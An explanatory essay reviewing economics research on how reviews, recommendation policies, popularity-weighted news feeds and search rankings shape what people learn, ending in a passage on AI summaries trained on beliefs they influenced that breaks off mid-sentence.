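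People can learn faster from a summary of reviews than from the full history, because what they see changes who buys, and so what their reviews reveal. Strictly finer rating systems, however, always lead to faster learning. *Fast and Slow Learning From Reviews*, an earlier version of the paper, noted that the choice of rating system alone could determine whether people with the same tastes learn very fast or very slowly.

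These results assume that shoppers can correct for selection, which is hard to do when glancing at a star rating. A biased rating may still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that, despite the bias in the ratings, it would identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions.

### When old ratings influence new ones

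Reviewers usually see the existing rating before adding their own. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, modelled a rater who follows the displayed ratings with some probability, γ, and otherwise gives an honest opinion. They proved that the displayed ratings still converge on the opinion of the whole population if γ stays below some limit less than one and no rating keeps too much weight. The effect of a finite number of fake ratings also eventually disappears. But imitation slows convergence, sometimes severely.

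One of their examples is a product that would average 4.36 stars if everybody rated it honestly. If the first rating is one star, its effect almost disappears after a thousand ratings without imitation, but when γ is 0.8, the expected average after a thousand ratings is only about 3.45 stars. The gap between the expected average and 4.36 shrinks in proportion to the number of ratings raised to the power of −0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many ratings.

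A platform can speed up this convergence by giving more weight to recent ratings, since they come from people who saw a more accurate display. If each rating's weight is proportional to its place in the sequence, the expected average after a thousand ratings rises to about 4.06. Xie and colleagues estimated from real ratings that imitation was stronger on TripAdvisor than on Amazon. Suitable weights sped up convergence by 62% on TripAdvisor and 41% on Amazon.

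The target in this model is what the whole population would say, and raters are drawn at random from it. The model therefore leaves out the selection effect, while *Learning from Reviews* leaves out imitation. Real ratings probably suffer from both, and giving recent ratings more weight would not help if most recent buyers were fans.

### Why recommending the favourite can preserve a mistake

Cascades waste evidence that people already have. Recommendations can also determine whether people produce new evidence, because a hotel gets no reviews if nobody stays there. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) argues that a platform that always gives the most accurate recommendation it can from current information will leave too many options untried.

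Suppose a town has two new hotels, the Park and the Lake, and all guests at a hotel have the same experience, which they score from 0 to 10. The Park's score is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so its expected score is 5. The Lake has a 30% chance of being a 10 and a 70% chance of being a 0, so its expected score is 3. Travellers arrive one at a time, and each wants the best stay they can get.

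The first traveller chooses the Park. If the platform publishes the score, the second will try the Lake only if the Park scored below 3. The Park scores 3 or higher 70% of the time, and then nobody ever tries the Lake. The Lake has a 30% chance of being perfect, so travellers miss a perfect hotel 21% of the time, even though each recommendation was the best available for the person who received it. Further reviews never correct the error because they all concern the Park.

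Kremer and colleagues showed how a platform could do better by withholding the score and telling the second traveller only which hotel to choose. The platform recommends the Lake whenever the Park scored below 6. Travellers know this rule, so a second traveller who is told to choose the Lake infers that the Park scored between 0 and 6, or 3 on average. The Lake is also worth 3 on average, so the traveller has no reason to refuse. The traveller therefore accepts the Lake even when the Park scored between 3 and 6, because the same recommendation is given when the Park scored below 3.

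If the Park scored between 6 and about 8.8, the platform sends the third traveller to the Lake. That traveller cannot tell whether the second one tried the Lake and loved it or nobody has tried it yet, but the chance that the second one loved it justifies the risk of going first. If the Park scored higher, the platform sends the fourth traveller to the Lake instead. By then somebody has tried the Lake in every case, and everyone afterwards can go to the better hotel.

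| What the platform reveals | How often anyone tries the Lake | Long-run average score of a stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 5.0 |
| Every score | 30% of the time | 5.8 |
| Only a recommendation, by the rule above | Always | 6.5 |

In the general model with two options, the number of people who get the worse one stays bounded however many arrive, so the average outcome approaches the best possible. Withholding would not work if the Park could never score below 3, because travellers would know that nobody before them had had a reason to try the Lake, and no recommendation would persuade them to go there.

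The improvement helps later travellers but leaves the second and third worse off. Compared with a platform that publishes every score, the second traveller loses an average of 0.45 points and the third about 0.77. The fourth loses almost nothing, and each traveller from the fifth on gains about 0.74. The total benefit is large for a popular town because most of its travellers come after the fourth.

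Some platforms already make this trade. Kremer and colleagues cited the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that the app sometimes sends a driver along a route precisely because it has no information about that route.

### Recommending without evidence

*Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015) studies a product that nobody would try without encouragement. The platform recommends it when there is good news, and sometimes when there is none, which Che and Hörner call "spam". The people who follow the spam recommendations produce the missing evidence.

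Suppose a new film has a 45% chance of being good, and watching it costs half of what a good film is worth. The platform's own research brings good news about one third of good films and never about bad ones. With no other information, nobody would watch. If the platform recommends the film to everyone when there is good news, and to a share α of viewers when there is none, a viewer who receives a recommendation should believe that the film is good with probability

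(0.15 + 0.30α) / (0.15 + 0.85α).

Here 0.15 is the chance that the film is good and the platform knows it, 0.30 is the chance that it is good but the platform doesn't know it, and 0.85 is the chance of no news. The result is at least the 50% viewers need if α is at most 0.6. The platform can therefore recommend an untested film to up to 60% of its viewers, and everyone who gets the recommendation will watch it.

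At that level, 77% of recommendations have no evidence behind them. In this example, these unfounded recommendations increase total welfare by only about 4%, assuming one later audience of the same size whose benefit is discounted by 10% for coming later. The gain would be larger with more future viewers, but 4% would be a poor reason to make three quarters of a platform's recommendations baseless.

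The best policy also changes over a product's life. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) concludes that a platform should make very few unfounded recommendations just after a release, when users would doubt that it had learned anything. It should then make more of them, and stop once it becomes sufficiently pessimistic about the product.

The policy that produces more evidence for later users does not deceive a Bayesian user, but it makes a naive one overconfident. In the film example, genuine good news would prove a film good, so a viewer who assumes that every recommendation reflects such news will be certain that the film is good, when the right probability is 50%.

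Both schemes also assume that the platform wants what is best for its users and follows its stated rule. Users would struggle to check either assumption, because an unfounded recommendation looks the same whether the platform is testing a film or trying to sell it. If users suspect the platform is trying to sell films, they will stop following even well-founded recommendations, and the platform will no longer be able to get anyone to explore.

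Paying people to explore avoids the secrecy. Che and Hörner mentioned Amazon's Vine programme, which gives free products to selected reviewers, but thought payment had limited scope because a platform can rarely verify that a reviewer has tried a product conscientiously. They also found that, even by their own measure, a platform may do best to be candid and recommend only what the evidence supports when trying something is a greater burden for some users than for others and the platform cannot observe each user's burden.

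## News feeds that favour popular stories

A news feed shows users the evidence itself, a few stories at a time, whereas a star rating summarises earlier users' experience. But what earlier users share affects which stories later users see. Even when earlier users reason correctly and want to share the truth, their sharing can either help or mislead later users. Dasaratha and He modelled a feed that favours popular stories and found that favouring them makes users better informed, up to a point. Beyond that point, the platform can get stuck in a state where most of what people share is false, even though most new stories are true.

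### How the model works

Suppose people use a platform to find out whether zinc lozenges shorten colds, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each story on the platform either favours the lozenges or goes against them. A story counts as true if it points to the right answer. The platform starts with a few stories, and then users arrive one at a time. Each user does four things:

1. They find a story outside the platform, such as a newspaper report. This is their private signal, and it is true with probability q.
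2. They read a feed of K stories from those already on the platform.
3. They share C of the K stories, and each share adds 1 to a story's popularity.
4. They post their own story, which starts with a popularity of 1.

The *virality weight*, λ, determines how strongly the feed favours popular stories. The platform fills each place in the feed separately. With probability λ, it picks a story in proportion to its popularity, so a story with a popularity of 10 is ten times as likely to be picked as one with a popularity of 1. Otherwise, it picks any story with equal probability.

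Users gain from each true story they share and lose nothing by sharing a false one. They are Bayesian and know how the feed works. They do not see how popular or old a story is, or know how many users came before them.

*Viral accuracy*, x, is the share of all popularity that belongs to true stories. It can be very different from the share of stories that are true, which approaches q as more people post. In a large population, each place in the feed holds a true story with probability

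p = λx + (1 − λ)q

### Where new popularity goes

Suppose for now that everyone follows the *majority rule*, which means sharing stories from whichever side has more places in the feed. If K is odd and C is less than half of K, the larger side always has enough stories to share.

Each user adds C + 1 units of popularity. One goes to their own story, which is true with probability q. The other C all go to true stories if most of the feed is true, and all to false ones if it isn't. The expected share of new popularity that goes to true stories, which Dasaratha and He call the *inflow accuracy*, is therefore

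φ(x) = [q + C × P(most of the K stories are true)] / (1 + C)

Viral accuracy tends to move towards the inflow accuracy. In the long run it can settle only where the two are equal.

In one example, a feed shows seven stories, each user shares three of them, q = 0.55, and popularity fills every place (λ = 1). If true stories have 60% of the popularity, they make up most of the feed 71% of the time and get 67% of new popularity. If they have 40%, they make up most of the feed only 29% of the time and get 35% of new popularity, so in both cases the more popular side increases its share.

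Inflow accuracy equals viral accuracy at about 0.15, 0.48 and 0.88. The middle value is a tipping point, because viral accuracy tends to move away from it whether it starts just above or just below. The values 0.15 and 0.88 are *steady states*, where the platform can remain indefinitely.

When viral accuracy is 0.88, more than 99% of shares go to true stories. Viral accuracy is no higher because 45% of newly posted stories are false, and each starts with a popularity of 1. At a viral accuracy of 0.15, about 99% of shares go to false stories, with the average false story shared 6.6 times and the average true story 0.06 times. Dasaratha and He call a steady state *misleading* if most stories shown in feeds are false, as here, and *informative* if most are true.

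Chance determines which outcome the platform reaches. With q = 0.55, the first seven stories will be mostly false 39% of the time. Luck matters most at the beginning, because each new user adds the same amount of popularity to a growing total. A 2009 post on Reddit's company blog, which Dasaratha and He quote, described a similar loop in real comment threads. Comments that got a few early upvotes moved to the top, where more people read and upvoted them.

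An information cascade persists because later choices add no evidence. Here, by contrast, every user posts a new independent signal, and 55% of these signals contradict the false belief. Anyone who read a large random sample of the stories would discover the truth, but hardly anyone sees the true stories because so few users have shared them.

A platform with a smaller feed can recover from a bad start. If users read three stories and share one, their own posts make up half of all new popularity. True stories with 40% of existing popularity would then get 45% of new popularity, so their share would rise. In this example, a difference of ten percentage points in true stories' share of existing popularity never changes their share of new popularity by more than 7.5 points, so an early lead shrinks instead of growing. Their share settles near 60% wherever it starts.

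The small feed is safe but much less informative than the large one at its best. The large feed would have higher viral accuracy on average unless it ended in its misleading steady state more than about 39% of the time. When it does fail, however, it misleads nearly everyone about the same question.

### The critical virality weight

The danger depends on λ. The table shows the steady states for the seven-story feed when users follow the majority rule.

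| Virality weight λ | Viral accuracy at the informative steady state | Viral accuracy at the misleading steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | None |
| 0.3 | 63% | None |
| 0.6 | 78% | None |
| 0.76 | 85% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 16% |
| 1 | 88% | 15% |

The *critical virality weight*, λ*, is the lowest λ at which the majority rule produces a misleading steady state. In this example it is about 0.76. Dasaratha and He's central theorem is about very large populations in equilibrium, where each user's strategy is the best response to everyone else's. When λ is above zero but below λ*, the majority rule is the only equilibrium, and it has a single steady state whose viral accuracy is above q and rises with λ. When λ is at or above λ*, every equilibrium has some chance of ending in a misleading steady state.

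Popularity helps below the threshold because each share reflects what the sharer had already read, and a higher λ brings more of these past judgements into the feed.

When λ reaches the threshold, the misleading steady state appears suddenly at 31%, well below one half. When λ is slightly lower, a platform with a bad start always recovers, although it climbs very slowly near 31%. At the threshold, the upward pull disappears at exactly 31%. As a platform approaches 31% from below, the pull weakens and each new user has less effect on the total. Dasaratha and He proved that the platform has a positive probability of never getting past 31%.

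Expected accuracy therefore drops abruptly at the threshold. In the paper's simulations of feeds with six, eight and ten stories, the platform ended in a misleading steady state more than 22% of the time at every λ tested above the threshold. If the seven-story platform did so 22% of the time, its expected viral accuracy would fall from 85% to about 73% as λ crossed 0.76.

Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 lifts the informative steady state by only about three percentage points. That gain would justify the risk only if the platform went wrong less than about 5% of the time. A platform that raised λ gradually and measured accuracy at each step would see steady improvement until just before the drop.

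### Why correct reasoning does not prevent it

Bayesian users know that the platform may have gone wrong, but they cannot correct for it completely. To see why, suppose an equilibrium had no misleading steady state. Stories in the feed would then be more reliable than a user's own story, so users would have no reason for caution and would do best to follow the majority of the feed. But if everyone does that when λ is above the threshold, a misleading steady state exists, which contradicts the assumption.

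Users also can't tell which steady state the platform is in. Suppose the seven-story platform with λ = 1 ends in the misleading state a quarter of the time, and a user's feed contains seven stories in favour of zinc. If these were independent signals with an accuracy of 0.88, the odds that zinc works would be more than a million to one. But the user would also expect such a feed if zinc did nothing and false stories had become popular. Allowing for this, they should be only 79% confident that zinc works, before counting their own story.

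That level of confidence is right on average, because across many such platforms 79% of the users with unanimous feeds would be right. On any one platform, however, nearly all of them would be right or nearly all would be wrong, so users can be well calibrated and still make the same mistake together.

Dasaratha and He estimated how users would behave above the threshold when q = 0.55 and C = 3. Just above it, the majority rule is still an equilibrium. At higher values of λ, users sometimes follow their own story when one side of the feed leads by only two stories. At λ = 1, they do this about 19% of the time with a feed of six stories and 72% with a feed of eight. With a feed of ten, they always follow their own story when the lead is two, and follow the feed only when one side leads by at least four.

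This caution was not enough to keep false stories from ending up with most of the popularity. The table shows how often this happened on simulated platforms with λ = 1. Each figure comes from 10,000 runs with 40,000 users each.

| Stories in the feed | Runs that ended with mostly false popularity |
|---|---|
| 6 | 35.7% |
| 8 | 28.2% |
| 10 | 28.1% |

In the misleading steady states, users' average belief in the right answer after reading the feed was below 38% in every setting. They would have done better to rely only on their own story, which was right 55% of the time.

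Caution can also reverse the effect of a design change. In the range where users sometimes follow their own story, further increases in λ raised expected accuracy, because their extra caution outweighed the direct effect of a feed that favoured popular stories more strongly. A platform that assumed users would not change their behaviour would wrongly predict a fall in accuracy.

### What the platform could notice

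The overall pattern of sharing gives little away. Dasaratha and He showed that popularity follows a power law at any steady state when λ is above zero: among the most popular stories, the number with popularity r falls in proportion to r raised to some negative power. At λ = 1, the exponent for stories on one side is

γ = 2 + (that side's share of new stories) / (that side's shares per user)

A lower exponent means that more stories become extremely popular. In the seven-story example, the exponent is about 2.18 for true stories at the informative steady state and 2.15 for false stories at the misleading one. These values are so close that you could hardly tell which steady state a platform was in from the inequality of its share counts alone.

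Comparing each side's popularity with its number of stories would be more revealing. In the misleading steady state, the side with 85% of the popularity has only 45% of the stories. A platform can count both, but a user who sees seven stories cannot. This test depends on each story being an independent signal, so one person could defeat it by posting the same false report under a hundred names.

### What raises or lowers the threshold

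Dasaratha and He proved that the critical virality weight rises when users' own signals are more accurate and falls when users share more stories. In the seven-story example, increasing the signal accuracy q from 0.55 to 0.60 raises this threshold from about 0.76 to 0.83. If q is above about 0.82, there is no misleading steady state at any virality weight λ. With q at 0.55, sharing two stories instead of three raises the threshold to about 0.85, and sharing only one eliminates the misleading steady state at every λ.

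Longer feeds generally lower the threshold, because the majority in a larger sample is more likely to match whichever side is already popular. But adding a story can raise the threshold when it makes K even, because the feed can then be evenly split, and users follow their own story in a tie, which brings in independent evidence. With q = 0.55 and C = 3, the threshold is about 0.76 for seven stories, 0.78 for eight and 0.70 for nine.

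In *Learning from Viral Content*, Dasaratha and He describe the pattern as a danger of too much social information relative to the quality of what users learn elsewhere. People on real platforms share only a small fraction of what they read, but long feeds can undo any protection this gives. Even if each user shares only one story, a misleading steady state becomes possible at λ = 1 once the feed has eleven stories.

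The assumption that everyone posts an original story matters even more. Many users only share or like what others have posted. Suppose one user in ten posts a story, everybody reads three and shares one, and λ = 1. Original posts now make up only one eleventh of new popularity, instead of half. Under the majority rule, even this short feed has a misleading steady state, in which true stories have about 6% of the popularity. The small feed in the earlier example avoided such a state only because its users supplied so much new evidence.

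### Random stories first, popular ones later

A platform can get the benefit of favouring popular stories with much less risk by changing λ over time. Dasaratha and He considered a feed that shows random stories when an issue is new (λ = 0) and later switches to popular ones (λ = 1).

During the first phase of the seven-story example, each feed is a fair sample of the evidence, and viral accuracy approaches 59%. This is above the tipping point of 48%, so viral accuracy tends to rise to 88% after the switch. With a long enough first phase and a large enough population, the chance of ending in a misleading steady state can be made arbitrarily small. It is then an equilibrium for users to follow the majority of their feed. The platform almost certainly reaches a steady state with viral accuracy at least as high as in any steady state under a constant λ, whatever strategy users follow.

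The random phase has to last a while. In this example, viral accuracy would still be below the tipping point more than 10% of the time after 100 users, but well under 1% of the time after 1,000. Early users get less informative feeds for the benefit of later users, much as when a platform sends early travellers to an untried hotel.

A platform could do even better by finding out the truth and showing only stories that match it, but Dasaratha and He noted that this could be controversial or difficult. Under their schedule, the platform doesn't have to judge which side is right. They suggested that regulators could limit how much platforms show viral content early in a discussion and relax the limit later.

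The platform must recognise when a new issue begins, which is easier for an election result than for a slow-moving argument about diet. The model also assumes that the right answer stays the same. If new events changed it, popularity built up under the old answer would favour outdated stories, and the platform might need another random phase.

*Learning from Viral Content* reports that feeds with less viral content are robust to attackers who manipulate what the platform shows, while feeds with more of it may be very sensitive. The tipping point may explain this difference. There is only one steady state below the critical weight, so the effect of a single burst of fake shares eventually fades, whereas a burst above that weight can do lasting damage.

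The platform is especially vulnerable at the moment of the switch. With viral accuracy at 59%, an attacker could push the seven-story platform below its tipping point by adding fake shares of false stories equal to about 24% of all existing popularity. Once viral accuracy had reached 88%, the attacker would need fake shares equal to about 84%. A platform that used this schedule would therefore have reason to check for fake accounts before switching, and perhaps to raise λ gradually.

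### Nudging users to trust their own evidence

Platforms can also try to change what users share. X, for instance, has asked users whether they want to read an article before reposting it. Dasaratha and He modelled such interventions as changes to the rewards for sharing. They found that an intervention is too weak to remove the misleading steady states that exist above the critical weight if users would still always follow the majority of the feed after the intervention on a platform without such states.

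Suppose users gain u from sharing a true story, and a nudge adds a reward of v for sharing one that agrees with their own. A user reads a feed of six in which four stories favour zinc and two go against it, and their own story goes against it too. If all these stories are equally reliable, three of the four favourable ones cancel the three unfavourable ones, and the probability that zinc works is q. Sharing a favourable story is worth qu, and sharing an unfavourable one is worth (1 − q)u + v. The nudge can change the user's choice only if

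v ≥ (2q − 1)u

The extra reward must be worth at least 10% of the reward for sharing a true story when q = 0.55, and at least 40% when q = 0.7. If the extra reward is smaller, every equilibrium has a misleading steady state. The result doesn't address whether a smaller extra reward could still make that outcome less common, and one that meets the minimum is not guaranteed to work.

A reminder to care about accuracy would have no effect in this model, because users already want to share true stories and doubling u would leave all their choices unchanged. Such reminders could help real users who share without thinking, but not those who have thought carefully about misleading evidence.

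### If users could see what is popular

In the basic model, users can't see popularity scores, but most platforms display likes or shares. The model would be much harder to solve if users could see every score, so Dasaratha and He studied a simpler version with two feeds. The regular feed is a random sample of the stories users have posted. The viral feed, like a list of trending topics, shows stories that have become popular. Whenever someone shares a regular story, a copy of it joins the viral pool with some probability. Users know which feed each story comes from.

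Misleading steady states still occur in every equilibrium if the viral feed is long enough and the regular feed has a better than even chance of containing at least C false stories, where C is the number of stories each user shares. With q = 0.55, a regular feed of seven stories, and C = 3, that chance is 68%.

If the viral feed were always informative, users would have good reason to trust a clear majority in it over their own story and the regular feed combined. They would then pick regular stories that agreed with the majority, and some of those would go viral, adding to that majority. Labelling stories as popular does not help users when they cannot tell whether popularity is a sign that a story is true.

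This extension makes the result more credible, but it uses only two categories of popularity, so it does not settle what would happen on a platform that shows exact counts. It also leaves open how long the viral feed must be to cause harm. A short list of trending stories beside a long random feed might be harmless.

### If users knew how early they were

Users in the model think they are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, so early users trust the feed as much as later ones do. Real users can often see a post's date or tell that a story has just broken. Those who know they are early might rely more on their own evidence, which could have some of the same benefits as an initial random phase.

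Dasaratha and He left open the case where users know that a discussion has only just begun. Users' strategies and the popularity of stories would then change together over time, and it is unclear whether viral accuracy would settle down. The simulated failure rates are therefore a poor guide to platforms where users have this knowledge.

### If users wanted something other than truth

Assuming that users want to share the truth makes the result stronger, because it shows that the platform can fail even with well-meaning users. The result also holds for other motives, provided that following the majority would be strictly best if there were no misleading steady state. People who simply want to share popular stories meet this condition, but people who care mainly about what the whole platform will believe in the long run may not. Dasaratha and He thought such users might avoid misleading steady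 states, perhaps because they would sometimes have reason to share a story they thought was probably wrong to keep its evidence in circulation.

Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024), in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News*, studied users who like both true stories and interesting ones. In their model, whether one story is true is independent of whether any other is, and false stories are more likely to seem very interesting. Users see one randomly drawn story at a time. Close attention can help them catch a false one, but it takes effort. When they share a story, the platform adds copies of it, which makes others more likely to see it.

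These users also know what proportion of the stories on the platform is currently true, which would help Dasaratha and He's users but is unknown to them. Even so, for some settings, chance can lead two platforms with the same starting point to very different proportions of true stories. Chance has the most effect when a platform is new and has few stories.

In the bad outcome, however, true stories become scarce enough that users, who know this, stop sharing altogether. They therefore do not keep spreading falsehoods they believe. This suggests that telling users how reliable the platform currently is would prevent more confident mistakes than telling them which stories are popular, if anyone could measure reliability while the truth was still in dispute.

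Attention also changes the effect of other remedies. Users pay more attention when false stories are harder to recognise, and this can more than make up for the added difficulty. Fact-checking only a small share of false stories can be worse than checking none, because users then trust stories without a warning more. By contrast, Danenberg and Fudenberg found that users' responses can strengthen the effect of reducing the supply of false stories by further increasing the proportion of true ones.

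## When popularity rankings favour the minority

When sites are ranked by popularity, those supporting a view can attract more clicks in total if there are fewer of them, with the same users and the same total number of sites. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) named this the *few-get-richer effect* in *The Few-get-richer*. The minority here is a minority of sites, whose view may be popular or unpopular with users.

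### How a few sites reach the top

Suppose a search about zinc lozenges and colds returns 20 sites. Eighteen say that the lozenges work and two say that they don't. Of every 100 users, 50 want to read a site in favour, 30 want one against, and 20 have no preference. The search engine ranks each site by the clicks it has received.

The model makes three assumptions. Sites fall into two classes that users can tell apart. Users differ in which class they prefer. And users favour high-ranked sites, so that a site one place higher is β times as likely to be clicked, other things being equal. The chance that a user clicks on a given site is proportional to

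β^(places above the bottom) × (user's preference for its side / number of sites on that side)

Suppose β is 1.1 and users with a preference click only on their own side. Even if the two opposing sites start at the bottom, the one in last place gets about 17 clicks per 100 users, because it shares 30 interested users with one other site. The top-ranked favourable site gets about 7, because 18 sites share 50 users. The opposing sites therefore climb to the top. There they attract 70% of the users with no preference, up from 26% at the bottom, and their combined clicks rise from 35 to 44 per 100 users.

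If the numbers of sites were reversed, with 18 against zinc and two in favour, the opposing sites would rank lowest and get 36 clicks in total. So a view that 30 users prefer gets 44 clicks when two sites support it and 36 when 18 do.

A user with no preference is more likely to click on a minority site than on the majority site directly above it if the majority has more than β times as many sites. With 20 sites and β = 1.1, this holds for a minority of nine sites or fewer. Germano and colleagues proved that such a minority ends up at the top with more than half of all clicks, provided that equal numbers of users prefer each side and that users with a preference are a small enough part of the population. The proof does not apply when the split is nearly even, because more than one final order may then be possible.

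The simulations covered less extreme tastes. In the main version, 40% of users preferred each side, and those users chose their own side 90% of the time before allowing for rank. A side's share of clicks fell steadily as its number of items grew, for every value of β tested. The effect persisted when seven times as many users preferred the larger side.

The model assumes that, before allowing for rank, users with no preference are equally likely to choose either *side*, even if one has 18 sites and the other two. If they were equally likely to choose any *site*, the two opposing sites in the example would still rise to the top, but they would get only 34 clicks in total, whereas 18 opposing sites would get 46. It is therefore safer to predict that scarce sites will rank highly than that they will attract more total traffic.

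### An experiment with cats and dogs

Germano and colleagues tested the effect on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then chose one picture to view from a vertical list of 20 buttons, with the cats initially at the top and the dogs at the bottom. Participants were in groups of about 100. The list reordered itself by clicks in half of the groups and stayed fixed in the others.

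| Dog pictures out of 20 | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, ranked by clicks | Simulated clicks on dogs, ranked by clicks, same mix of people in every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% | 47% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% | 75% |

Three dog pictures got fewer clicks than seventeen when the order was fixed, but more when the pictures were ranked by popularity. Dog people made up 55% of both ranked groups, so a difference in tastes does not explain this result. A difference in tastes probably does explain why eight dog pictures got more clicks than three, since 65% of the group with eight were dog people.

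The experiment had 786 participants, but it provides limited evidence because each ranking ran only once. Early clicks influenced later ones, so the 100 people in a group were not independent observations. The three dog pictures were a minority of the items, but they catered to the larger group of users, since dog people outnumbered cat people by 55% to 30% overall. The experiment therefore does not show that a view few people hold will rise to the top, a claim supported only by the simulations.

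The estimated value of β was 1.22. Rank also affects clicks on political news. In an experiment reported in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026), moving an article from the bottom of a list of ten to the top more than doubled its estimated chance of a click.

### When one side is right

Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, applied the same idea to a question with a correct answer, such as whether to vaccinate a child, rather than to pictures of cats and dogs. Each site reports one answer, which is right with some probability. Each user has a private signal about the answer, which is right with probability q, and an impression of what most sites report. In choosing what to read, users give weight γ to agreement with their own signal and weight 1 − γ to agreement with the majority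 of sites. They click more on high-ranked sites but do not treat rank as evidence.

Suppose there are 21 sites and most of them are right. Users' signals have an accuracy of 0.55, γ is one third, and everyone knows what most sites report. The table shows how many users eventually click on a false site.

| False sites out of 21 | Ranked by popularity | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
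| 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 18% | 15% |
| 4 to 10 | Close to 0% | 15% |

Only the 45% of users with a wrong signal ever click on a false site. In a random order, a third of them do. With a popularity ranking, a lone false site collects all of their clicks, rises to first place, and then wins over most of the others whose signals agree with it. Its share of traffic among M sites is

1 − γq(M − 1) / (γM − 1)

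When four or more false sites divide the same clicks, none gets enough to keep its place.

Unlike misleading steady states in news feeds, this result does not depend on early luck. If every site starts with some visibility and users do not favour high-ranked sites more than in proportion to their ranking scores, the expected long-run traffic is the same whatever the initial ranking.

Germano and colleagues warned that banning some unreliable sites could therefore increase the total traffic to those that remain. If a regulator removed three of the four false sites in this example, the remaining one's share of traffic would rise from almost nothing to 38%. The jump is so large because every user in the example knows what most sites report. If one user in ten were mistaken about that, the same ban would raise traffic to false sites from 26% to 45%. Removing all four sites would eliminate that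 traffic.

### When popularity beats a random order

Whether a popularity ranking helps depends on how many false sites there usually are, so it can lead fewer users to the right answer when sites are more accurate. In the same example, if each site is right 70% of the time, there are usually four or more false sites. A popularity ranking then leads 95% of users to a site with the right answer, compared with 83% for a random order. If each site is right 95% of the time, there are usually at most three false sites, and the popularity ranking leads only 78% of users to the right answer, compared with 90% for a random order.

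Germano and Sobbrio's general result has the same pattern. Ranking by popularity does at least as well as a random order when users have only a weak taste for like-minded news and a good idea of what most sites report. Each click then tends to direct later users towards better information. When that taste is stronger, ranking by popularity still does better if the sites are not too accurate, but above some level of accuracy a random order does better.

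Under both rankings, users do worse than they would by counting sites and believing the majority. The majority of the 21 sites is right 97% of the time when each site has an accuracy of 0.7, and almost always when each has an accuracy of 0.95. Users in the example know what the majority reports, so their errors come mainly from preferring to read what they agree with, which the ranking then reinforces. Users who knew how the system worked and could watch the ranking change could work out earlier users' signals, and eventually the truth.

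### Why personalization works in the opposite direction

A personalized ranking gives more weight to clicks from people like the user. In one example, half of users always read what most sites report, while the other half have a strong taste for like-minded news (γ = 2/3). Four of the 21 sites are false. With a single popularity ranking, 12% of all clicks eventually go to false sites. A separate ranking for each half raises this to 19%, which is worse than the 15% from a random order.

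In the single ranking, users in the first half push true sites up for everybody. Separate rankings remove this benefit, so the share of the second half who read false sites rises from 24% to 38%. The two halves also read increasingly different things, and Germano and Sobbrio proved that more personalization widens this gap when the groups are equal in size.

Personalization limits the influence users have on one another. When a question has the same right answer for everyone, personalization therefore tends to do harm under roughly the conditions in which popularity rankings help, and it can help when shared clicks would mislead people. When people want different things, as in choosing a restaurant, a personalized ranking may well be better.

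### What decides which side gains

The effect of a popularity ranking depends largely on whether the platform counts popularity per item or per viewpoint. In the first zinc example, each opposing site got far more clicks than each favourable one, although the favourable side had more clicks in total. If the search engine ranked sites by their side's total, the 18 favourable sites would take the top places, and the opposing sites would get 35 clicks per 100 users instead of 44. Germano and colleagues recommended that rankings use popularity in a way that is "neutral to the number of items in each class". Ranking by side totals would do that, but it would give the top places to whichever view more users already prefer, so it could amplify the majority view among users instead of the view held by a minority of sites. The platform would also have to sort sites by viewpoint, which is easy for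 cats and dogs but much harder for an argument about diet.

Whether a ranking favours the minority also depends on why people click. Users who click according to taste look for their side however low it ranks, which lets a few neglected sites climb. But in the feeds Dasaratha and He study, where users share what they think is true, a side that is rarely shown loses support, and having fewer stories does not help it.

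Rankings that count likes and shares give more influence to users who like and share more often. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) modelled a platform that gives more weight to a click followed by a like or share than to a click alone. People with extreme views like and share more often, so raising this extra weight increases engagement but also polarization and misinformation. Germano and colleagues propose taxing such interactions to discourage platforms from giving them so much weight. Survey data from Italy and the United States suggest that Facebook's 2018 feed change, which gave more weight to some kinds of engagement, contributed to ideological extremism and hostility between political camps.

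*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar model on 1,534 people. Each list had ten news articles, two from each of five political positions, so no position benefited from having fewer articles. When everyone shared a ranking based only on clicks, centrist articles rose to an average rank of 2.4. In the other version, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users had separate rankings, and a like or share counted 100 times as much as a click. Left-leaning and right-leaning users then clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly instead of centrist ones.

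The experiment changed personalization and the weight on engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the simulations, personalization had the stronger effect on polarization. *Ranking for engagement* assumes that people's signals and news reports are centred on the truth, so a report far from the centre is also far from the truth. But an extreme article is not necessarily false. When most people are wrong in the same direction, extra weight for the most committed users could bring a ranking closer to the truth.

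## AI summaries that learn from the beliefs they influence

A popularity ranking affects which sites people see first, but people still read the sites themselves. An AI summary gives them a few sentences instead. Readers adopt some of what they read and then write posts of their own, and developers train the next version of the AI partly on those posts. The AI therefore learns from beliefs it helped form. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the long-run outcome of this loop depends on whose beliefs the AI learns from, who relies on it and how quickly it updates. A design that brings one community closer to the efficient benchmark can push another further away.

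### How the loop works

Everyone starts with one private signal about a quantity, such as the number of days by which zinc lozenges shorten a cold. The signals are equally reliable and right on average, and no new evidence arrives later. People then follow the DeGroot rule. In each round the AI takes its own weighted average of people's current beliefs, m(t), and moves part of the way towards it:

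a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

Here a(t) is the AI's output, and the *persistence*, ρ, is how much of its previous output it keeps at each update. Low persistence means fast updating. People mix what they read from the AI with what they hear from their contacts:
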